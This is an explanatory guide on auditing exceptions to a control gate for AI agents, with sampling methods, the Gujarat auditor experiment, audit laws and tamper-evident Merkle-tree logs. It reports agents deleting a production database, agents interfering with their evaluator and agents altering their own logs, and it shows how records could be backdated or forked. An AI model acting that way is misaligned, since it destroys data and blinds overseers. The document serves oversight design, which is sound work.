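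Cases missing from the operator's list may well be the worst ones. The auditor therefore compares the list with execution records kept by someone other than the operator, such as the cloud provider's activity log. The auditor gets these records directly from the provider. Every high-consequence action in them should match either an accepted proof or an entry on the list. The gate's records for month 12 account for 2,600 actions. If the provider's log shows 2,650, 50 actions either bypassed the gate or went unrecorded. A program can match every action if the gate attaches an identifier to each call. Otherwise, the auditor can trace a random sample by hand.

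This comparison misses any system whose log the auditor did not request, so the auditor should also ask each provider which access tokens can delete data or move money, and find out who holds them. A token like this gives an agent that holds it a way around the gate, as at PocketOS, even if no agent has used it yet. Cryptography can help show that nobody has removed entries from a log, but it cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

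After the operator hands over the list, the auditor numbers the entries and draws a random sample. If the operator chose the cases or knew the selection in advance, it could alter those records to make them look better.

A reviewer then judges each case again without seeing the original verdict, under the same conditions as the operator's own blind reviews. The approver's written reason can reveal the verdict, so the reviewer should first judge the case on its facts, then read the reason and note whether it changes the answer. A second reviewer should judge some cases separately, because competent people can disagree.

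The audit report gives the share of exceptions found unjustified and the number the reviewer could not judge. If the reviewer finds 3 of 59 sampled cases unjustified and the operator withholds the facts of another 6, the unjustified share of the sample is between 5 percent (3 of 59) and 15 percent (9 of 59). Publishing both figures gives the operator a reason to withhold less.

### How many cases to check

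If a share p of exceptions is unjustified and the auditor draws n cases at random from a long list, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5 percent unjustified, 59 cases give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Lower rates require larger samples:

| Share unjustified | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
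| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The auditor needs to review 59 cases whether the operator granted two thousand exceptions or two million, and slightly fewer if the total is small (52 for 220 exceptions). At half an hour each, 59 cases take one reviewer about 30 hours. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every unjustified exception. A reviewer who recognises only 80 percent of them needs 74 cases.

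Even if a sample of 59 actions contains no unjustified ones, the full list of 820 could still contain about 40. If exactly one of the 820 was disastrous, the sample had only a 7 percent chance of including it.

Measuring the rate of unjustified exceptions takes a larger sample than detecting that some exist. If 6 of 59 sampled cases are unjustified, the true rate could be from about 4 to 21 percent. To estimate a rate of around 10 percent to within 3 points, the auditor needs to sample about 385 cases from a long list.

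### Sampling some exceptions more heavily

Broad exemptions and recent tier changes deserve more than their proportional share of the sample. One person's mistake in a broad exemption affects every action it covers, and the exemption may cover more actions each month without anyone editing it. A recent tier change has no track record, and the actions it affects no longer appear in ordinary exception reports.

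Heavier sampling of risky groups makes the raw result look worse than the whole list, so the auditor has to scale each group's result back to its full size. In this invented example, 2,000 actions ran without a proof:

| Group | Actions | Sampled | Found unjustified | Estimated total unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier changes in the past three months | 100 | 60 | 12 | 20 |
| Broad exemptions | 300 | 60 | 9 | 45 |
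| All other exceptions and older tier changes | 1,600 | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 23 | 105 |

The reviewer found 23 of the 200 sampled cases unjustified, or 11.5 percent, but the estimate for the full list is 105 of 2,000, or about 5 percent. The recent tier changes have by far the highest rate of unjustified cases, at 20 percent. A simple random sample of 200 would have included only about ten of these changes.

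Every group of exceptions needs some chance of selection, or teams will learn where to put the ones they don't want anyone to see. The auditor should also examine the scope of broad exemptions, because a sample of past actions does not include what an agent might do under them later.

### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

An audit is useful only if the auditor reports honestly. The best evidence on how to get honest reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor. The plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

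The existing system had strict formal rules. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

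The experiment randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom the plant could not dismiss. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' pollution readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

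For comparison, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, where auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors at those plants reported 73 percent of readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The re-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. An operator can look for the same bunching in risk scores just below a tier boundary.

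Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, but 39 percent of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

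The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants cut the most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 percent of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70 percent of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit.

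The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also caution that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### What carries over to AI

An AI operator that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, because the auditor wants next year's contract. Several operators could instead pay into a common fund run by an insurer or an industry body, which would assign the auditors. The fund could also pay a second reviewer to recheck a random fifth of each auditor's cases. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat, where a plant's pollution could change after the audit, because a complete record of an agent's action stays the same.

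Gujarat's practice of paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy, because its auditors took physical measurements that someone else could repeat, whereas deciding whether an override was justified takes judgement. Paying reviewers to agree with a second reviewer might lead both to give the answer they expect from the other. Basing the pay on planted cases with known answers would be safer.

Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few firms yet have experience checking agents' actions. Auditors need time to learn an operator's tools and tiers. For audits that require a lot of learning, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year.

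Honest reports may achieve little if they have no consequences. A customer's contract could, for example, require the operator to stop granting new exemptions when the unjustified rate passes 5 percent. The completeness test also matters, because an audit of the listed exceptions will look reassuring if the worst ones are not on the list. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants in the comparison group were among them.

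### Who could carry out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team outside the product line | Can see everything, including customer data | Knows the gate and its tools | Weak, because it shares the operator's management | Nothing leaves the company |
| Firm hired by the operator | Depends on the contract or the law | Varies | Weak if the operator chooses and pays | Confidentiality agreement |
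| Evaluator embedded in the company | Close to an employee's, with exclusions | Strong on models, but has to learn the gate | Better if unpaid, but the operator still grants the access | Operator may redact reports |
| Regulator | Can demand records if the law allows | Depends on budget and hiring | Strongest | Depends on the law |

An internal team can check a few cases every week at little cost, but it cannot reassure customers who distrust the company. A regulator can reassure them, but it has too many companies to check each one often. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the state's High Court introduced outside audits because inspections were not working.

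In the newest arrangement, outside evaluators work inside the AI company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

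METR had much less freedom in its early work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said its tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be called audits, because it had worked under confidentiality agreements and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

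The new arrangement still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Excluding customer data would be a serious problem in an audit of exceptions, because the outside reviewer may need to know whether a deleted volume held any. One solution is for the outside reviewer to choose the cases and watch a sample of the checks, while the internal team opens the data and records whether it includes customer data.

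METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), so it still depends on their goodwill. CNA reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Some critics doubt that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This objection is strong against an open-ended review of a whole company but much weaker against an audit of exceptions, where reviewers answer one narrow question about each case in a random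 sample. Six people could judge 59 cases in a day.

Most operators would probably do best to combine internal and outside review. The internal team would run the full procedure every month, and an outsider whom the operator did not choose would check the list of exceptions for completeness and re-judge a random fifth of the cases.

### What laws and pledges require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed as SB 315, applies to "large frontier developers", which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, each developer must hire a third party every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" with the Act's section on these frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

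According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days.

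But the developer still hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and a ban on financial interests does not remove the auditor's wish to be hired again. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework that the developer writes, so the audit would cover exceptions at a gate only if the framework promised a gate or controls on exceptions. A company that only uses agents, such as PocketOS, is not a frontier developer.

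California has regulated auditors instead. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, SB 813, establishes how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. California's Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) analysed an earlier version of AB 1405 and described minimum standards for audits under any state statute. Such standards apply only when another law calls for an audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law does.

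The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the registry as premature. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. That may be true for broad questions about a model's safety, but an audit of exceptions is easier to standardise because its sample size, completeness test and blinding can be specified in advance.

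On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main terms. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

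An exemption register could count as one of those controls, but the accord does not require a company to keep one or show it to the auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies sell cloud services that customers use to run agents.

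On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we will do the same", as Prothom Alo reported in *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed a month later. OpenAI had then only promised one, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These evaluators are meant to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. METR could examine exceptions for agents under that remit, but the published terms do not commit it to.

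*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making auditing and embedded evaluators part of federal law. A federal law could also override the Illinois audit before it starts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October post by the blogger thezvi, discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced significant parts of state law. Amodei has since opposed broad preemption, according to thezvi's December commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

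As of December 2026, none of these laws or pledges specifically requires anyone to audit exceptions for individual agent actions. An operator that wants such an audit has to arrange it by contract.

### Audits of agents that act in seconds

An exemption usually outlasts the first action taken under it, and an audit can stop it from being used again. But an audit is not a substitute for the gate. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and a year-end audit could not have prevented that.

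An outside audit prevents more harm the sooner it stops an unjustified exemption. If agents use such an exemption 150 times a month and the auditor comes once a year, it will cover about 900 actions on average before the audit. The auditor could instead judge five randomly chosen exceptions every working day, reaching 59 in about twelve days. If the unjustified exemption accounted for 150 of the month's 220 exempted and overridden actions, the auditor would almost certainly find it on the first day. The contract should let the auditor suspend an exemption immediately, because finding it quickly achieves little if the operator takes a month to respond.

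The operator can delay new broad exemptions so that an auditor can check them first. It might give the auditor two working days to object and allow a one-off override in urgent cases. The auditor would then share responsibility for the exemptions that go ahead, so somebody else should review those later.

Audits can also influence decisions before an action runs. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution when they could expect accurate reports to reach a regulator that punished the worst offenders. An engineer who knows that an outside auditor may re-judge an override has a similar reason to read the request before approving it. The AI agent may not respond to that pressure at all.

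Even a daily audit is too late for an action that could cause a disaster the first time it goes wrong. The operator should allow no exceptions for such actions, or require an outsider to approve each exception before the action runs. More frequent audits also don't help if agents can change the evidence. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes OpenAI agents that attacked systems outside their instructions and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Auditors need records that neither the agents nor the operator can change.

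## Tamper-evident logs of rules and exceptions

Audits and counts of exceptions both depend on old records. An operator who can edit those records can backdate an exemption, and an agent with the same access can remove the record of a refused deletion. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest keeper from altering digital records. A *tamper-evident log* instead lets someone who doesn't trust the keeper detect alterations.

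### What to record

A gate's log needs entries for:

- each version of the tier rules, proof thresholds, specification and world model, and of any program that calculates a risk score
- each exemption, renewal, override and reclassification, with the fields described earlier
- each action that the gate ran or refused, with the version of the rules that applied and any exception it used.

For a long set of rules, the log entry can hold a hash of the text, provided that the operator also keeps the text. If the entry omits the rules' version number, an auditor who examines a March deletion in December may judge it by rules that didn't exist in March.

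The log should also include the reference classification from the first day. Otherwise the operator could replace it with a looser one, present that as the original, and improve every later coverage figure.

The log should record the rule version and the exception in separate fields. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) staged an incident in which a document containing malicious instructions misled an agent, then searched for the policy check that had applied. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so the advantage of searching by field may be smaller in practice.

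### From a hash to a tree

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns text of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different texts that share one.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1 ‖ entry n)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. If someone edits entry 500 of 1,000, its hash changes, and so do the 500 hashes after it. A reader who saved only the last hash can detect the edit by recalculating the chain.

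But a chain is slow to check. To confirm that entry 500 belongs to the log, the reader needs everything after it. Crosby and Wallach estimate that checking a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million could require 800 megabytes of data. Their design needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*.

A Merkle tree hashes each entry separately, then joins the hashes in pairs until one is left, the *root*. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two steps as follows:

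leaf hash = H(0 ‖ entry)

node hash = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this invented example uses two-digit numbers. Joining two of them gives the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right.

| Entry | Logged on | Content | Leaf hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Tier rules, version 7 | 12 |
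| 2 | 10 March | Exemption 31, for staging volumes | 45 |
| 3 | 12 March | Deletion of volume "archive-4" after an override, under version 7 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 March | Exemption 32, for archive volumes, starting 14 March | 71 |

Entries 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which gives 51.

Entries 3 and 4: 3 × 30 + 7 × 71 = 587, which gives 87.

Root: 3 × 51 + 7 × 87 = 762, which gives 62.

Suppose a reader knows that the root is 62 and wants to confirm that exemption 31 is in the log. The operator sends entry 2, which records exemption 31, and two hashes, 12 and 87. The reader hashes the entry to get 45, hashes 12 and 45 together to get 51, then hashes 51 and 87 together to get 62, the root. This is an *inclusion proof*, and it doesn't reveal the text of the other three entries.

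Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

### Signed tree heads

An inclusion proof is only as trustworthy as the root it leads to. The operator therefore publishes a *signed tree head*, which states the number of entries, the root and the time. The operator signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The operator cannot later deny having published that root unless it claims the key was stolen.

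A second kind of proof, a *consistency proof*, shows that a log has only grown since an earlier tree head. Suppose that by 20 March the example log has two more entries, which join to give 38. Then 3 × 62 + 7 × 38 = 452, which gives a new root of 52. A reader who saved the old root, 62, asks for a consistency proof and receives 38. The reader joins 62 and 38 and compares the result with the new tree head. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of about a million entries, Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound of 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for this proof.

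"Certificate Transparency", an experimental specification, describes a log of website certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. An issuer may, by mistake or otherwise, give an impostor a certificate for a bank's address. The log doesn't prevent this, but it lets the bank find certificates it never requested. A log of exemptions could similarly let customers find exemptions that put their data at risk.

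### An attempt to backdate an exemption

Suppose the deletion of "archive-4" on 12 March turns out to have destroyed customer records. The engineer who overrode the gate's refusal wants it to look as if exemption 32 had already permitted the deletion, so on 20 March they change the exemption's start date from 14 March to 11 March.

The edit changes the leaf hash of entry 4 from 71 to, say, 72. The combined hash of entries 3 and 4 then changes from 87 to 94, and the root of the first four entries becomes 11. But on 15 March the operator published a tree head for four entries with a root of 62. Anyone who kept that tree head can see that one of those entries has changed.

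An engineer with access to the signing key might also rebuild the whole log. With the altered entry and the two later ones, the root is 99, and the engineer signs a new tree head to match. The signature is valid and every inclusion proof works, so the rebuilt log has no internal flaw. It fails when a reader who saved the root 62 asks for a consistency proof, because the operator must supply a hash that combines with 62 to give 99. In the two-digit arithmetic, 59 would work, but with SHA-256 nobody knows how to find such a hash.

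The engineer could also leave the old entries alone and add a new one that reads "exemption for archive volumes, in force from 11 March". Every proof would then succeed, because entries were only added. But the new entry is number 7, and the tree head of 15 March covered only four entries, so the exemption was not in the log when the deletion ran. The gate should therefore apply an exemption only from the time it enters the log, regardless of the date in its text.

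Late approvals are sometimes made in good faith. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) lets the person who authorised an agent approve a blocked or escalated action afterwards through a new signed record. The old record stays unchanged, so a reader can see that the approval came later.

All three attempts succeed if nobody kept the tree head of 15 March or looked at it again. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check a particular tree head. Since a consistency proof is smaller than a kilobyte, an auditor's program can check every tree head as it appears.

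### Actions that never reach the log

A log can't show an action that nobody recorded, so the operator should make the log entry a condition of running the action. In Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would leave an issuer who skips the log with an unusable certificate.

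A gate can use the same incentive. The program that holds the credentials for deleting volumes would run a deletion only after receiving a signed receipt for its log entry. The receipt used for websites is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. That is too weak for an irreversible action, because the log could crash before adding the entry. At a gate, the entry should be in permanent storage before the action starts. A second entry should then record the result, so that a request without a result shows up as interrupted.

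A tamper-evident log works only if the agent has no way to act outside it. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), the agent collects evidence that an action meets its conditions, but a separate hub decides whether the action may run and logs the decision. The agent has no authority to carry out high-risk actions itself. Racioppi puts a proxy between the agent and its tools, and the tools accept connections only from the proxy. Neither log would show an action taken with a forgotten access token, so the auditor still needs the cloud provider's records.

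Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway runs a published version of the software with logging switched on. The researchers leave this to future work and note that a stolen certification key would defeat the check.

### A missing end

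If somebody deletes the last ten entries of a log, the remaining entries still form a valid log. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last event, which had no later entry to reveal them. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge that the hash chain in *PerceptFence*, their filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, also cannot detect entries missing from the end.

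A published tree head records how many entries the log had, so it can reveal whether entries were later removed from the end. If Monday's tree head covers 6,000 entries and Tuesday's log has only 5,990, entries have been removed. Tree heads can't reveal the removal of entries added since the last one was published, so the operator should publish one at least every hour and after every exception. The engineer who requested an exception should also keep its receipt, which proves that the entry existed even if it is removed before the next tree head is published.

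An operator might hide a deletion by delaying the next tree head. Laurie and colleagues require a fresh signature at fixed intervals even when the log has no new entries, so a missing tree head is a reason to investigate.

### Two versions of the same log

An operator could keep two versions of the log, one for its engineers that includes exemption 32 and one for the auditor that omits it. The operator only adds to each version and never changes earlier entries, so each reader's consistency proofs succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can get around their checks this way, but their specification doesn't cover the solution.

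Readers can detect a forked log only by comparing tree heads. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree alone detected any of ten forked logs, but comparing the forks with roots published elsewhere detected all ten. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a tree head pass it on to auditors, or that the operator publish it where all readers see the same one.

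The operator can also appoint *witnesses*, independent parties who each remember the last tree head they signed. A witness signs a new one only after checking that it is consistent with the old one, and readers reject tree heads with too few signatures. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. To maintain two versions, the operator needs k signatures on each, so the number of witnesses who sign both is at least:

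2k − n

With five witnesses and three required signatures, any two sets of signers share at least one witness, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to get two conflicting tree heads accepted. Requiring four signatures raises the minimum overlap to three witnesses, but readers will then reject every new tree head whenever two witnesses are offline.

A customer, an insurer and the outside auditor would be good witnesses for a gate's log. They would see only hashes and entry counts, so the operator wouldn't have to show them any customer data.

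### Accurate records of false statements

The log will preserve a reason whether or not it is true. If an engineer writes "no customer data on this volume" and an approver signs it, every proof will confirm only that the engineer wrote it and the approver signed it.

Salfeld-Nebgen's design makes false statements harder by taking each fact from a system that should have that information. For example, before an agent can release new software, the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner must each sign a statement. Each statement names the request and expires after a short time, so the agent cannot reuse one from an earlier release. Before an agent deletes a volume, the backup system could sign a statement that a restorable copy exists.

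However, a faulty backup system will sign a false statement, and a backup may disappear between the statement and the deletion. The outside audit therefore still has to determine whether a logged exception was justified.

### Agents that can reach their own records

Outside copies of a log matter more when an agent can write to its own log, even if nobody suspects the agent of deception. An agent asked to free disk space might delete old log files along with other clutter. One that has learned to finish tasks without errors might remove an error message instead of fixing the cause. An agent can also alter thousands of entries before anyone opens the log.

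In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) treats the agent as untrusted from the start. A small separate program writes the log, and agents cannot change what it has written. At a gate, an agent should be able to submit a request for logging but not sign, edit or delete entries. The signing key should be on a machine that the agent's tools cannot reach.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that if an agent or an intruder takes over the machine that writes a tamper-evident log, nobody can trust new entries. Earlier entries can still be checked if their tree heads were already stored elsewhere.

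### Four designs from 2026

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines when a program can correctly confirm to its caller that a record exists. If the program confirms the record before it reaches permanent storage, a crash can erase the record of an action that has already run. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, therefore returns a signed receipt showing whether the record was in permanent storage. The table compares the prototype with three other designs.

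| Design | What a record ties together | Who controls the log and keys | Measured cost | Admitted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Proposed action, policy version, human approval, actual command and result | The operator, who also publishes roots on a blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Actions that bypass the recorder, and delayed publication of roots |
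| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, by Beshane | Request, decision and a hash of the exact policy text | The operator signs, and auditors obtain the public key separately | 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for storage, 16 with | Bypass, records left out before sealing, two versions, and a return to an older copy |
| PunkGo, by Zhang | Actor, action, target and a hash of the details | A trusted program on the user's own computer | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action | Anyone with full control of the computer, and two versions |
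| Mandato, by Racioppi | Tool call, decision and the exact versions of the signed authorisation | The person granting authority signs it, and an outside service timestamps the log | None published | Records left out before the next timestamp |

The speeds are not directly comparable because each team used its own workload. Agent Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds probably does not include waiting for permanent storage. In Beshane's tests, that wait took about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 16 with four, because the system could write only one record at a time. At a gate that runs 2,000 high-consequence actions a month, waiting 16 milliseconds for each adds up to 32 seconds a month, so the operator has little reason to skip the wait. A gate that logged every minor call could reach the limit of about 240 records a second.

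The gap Zhang admits matters most when the operator is the suspect. PunkGo protects individuals who want to know what an agent did on their own computers, but anyone with full control of the computer can stop the program and rebuild the log. A customer could rely on the log as evidence against an operator only if copies of its roots were kept outside the operator's control.

Mandato comes closest to recording exemptions the way this kind of gate needs. Each record names the document that permitted the action, and whoever granted the permission has signed that document. But Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi has published a measurement plan but no results. Beshane's experience with RuntimeGuard is a reason to wait for those results. An earlier RuntimeGuard paper made performance claims that its released prototype did not reproduce, and Beshane rebuilt the system with fewer claims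 and tests for each one.

Of the four, only Agent Flight Recorder has published tests of an outside anchor against forks. It publishes its roots on a *blockchain*, a public record that many independent computers maintain. Publishing one root for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing one for every 10 events on the cheap network would cost about $23 and, at one event a second, cut the unprotected period from 100 seconds to 10. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices.

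Most gates probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor beforehand. A blockchain helps when two companies have a dispute but never agreed on a neutral party, for example after one company's agent has passed a task to the other's. It doesn't store the records, so if the operator loses them, the published root shows only that a log once existed.

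An operator building a gate now could combine Beshane's receipt, Mandato's link to a signed permission and regular publication of roots. The operator would also have to log rule changes as separate entries, because a hash of the policy identifies the rules in force but doesn't record who changed them or why.

### Publishing commitments without contents

A tree head contains only a root, a time and a number of entries. An operator can therefore publish one every hour without disclosing customers' names or weaknesses in the gate. If the log contains only exceptions, outsiders can count them. Logging ordinary actions in the same tree hides the number of exceptions from people who see only the tree heads.

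Hashes of single fields need more care. Beshane warns that hashing does not hide a value that has few possibilities. If a record contains the hash of a payment in whole dollars, up to 100,000 dollars, anyone with a laptop can hash all 100,000 amounts and see which one matches. Adding a long random number prevents this:

commitment = H(random number ‖ value)

The operator keeps the random number secret and gives it to the auditor along with the value. The auditor recalculates the hash to check that the value has not changed since the entry was made.

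Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full record of each event under its own key and put only hashes and basic details in the log. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, which do not decrypt the other records. But the operator derives each event's key from a key for its batch, so a court order for the batch key would expose every event in that batch.

### Deletion and retention

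A log designed to reveal deletions can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, such as the one in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The operator can delete an entry's text but keep its leaf hash, and the proofs for all other entries will still work. If the text is easy to guess, the hash should include a random number, which the operator deletes along with the text.

An operator can make an encrypted record unreadable by destroying its key and leaving the encrypted text in place. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from the batch key. The batch key comes from a master secret, so by the same reasoning the operator would have to replace that too. Giving each record an independent random key would be simpler, since deleting that key would affect no other record. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether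 destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps data and on whether the remaining details can still identify someone.

An operator may also want to delete routine records in bulk to save space, without giving itself a way to hide exceptions. In Crosby and Wallach's method, the gate flags each important entry when logging it. Every node in the tree then carries a flag if either node below it does, and the hashes cover the flags. When the operator deletes a branch, it keeps the branch's top node. If that node has no flag, this proves that the branch contained no flagged entries.

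If the gate flags every rule change and exception, the same method gives an auditor a list of them and a proof that no flagged entry is missing. If each node also records the largest payment below it, the operator can prove that a list of payments above 10,000 dollars is complete. Both proofs depend on the gate having set the flags and amounts correctly.

According to Zhang, the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Six months is too short for measuring drift, which may require comparing this year's actions with rules from several years ago. The operator should keep rule versions and exceptions for as long as it uses the reference classification. Before deleting the details of a routine action, the operator should also log the tier that the original rules would have assigned, because nobody will be able to calculate it afterwards.
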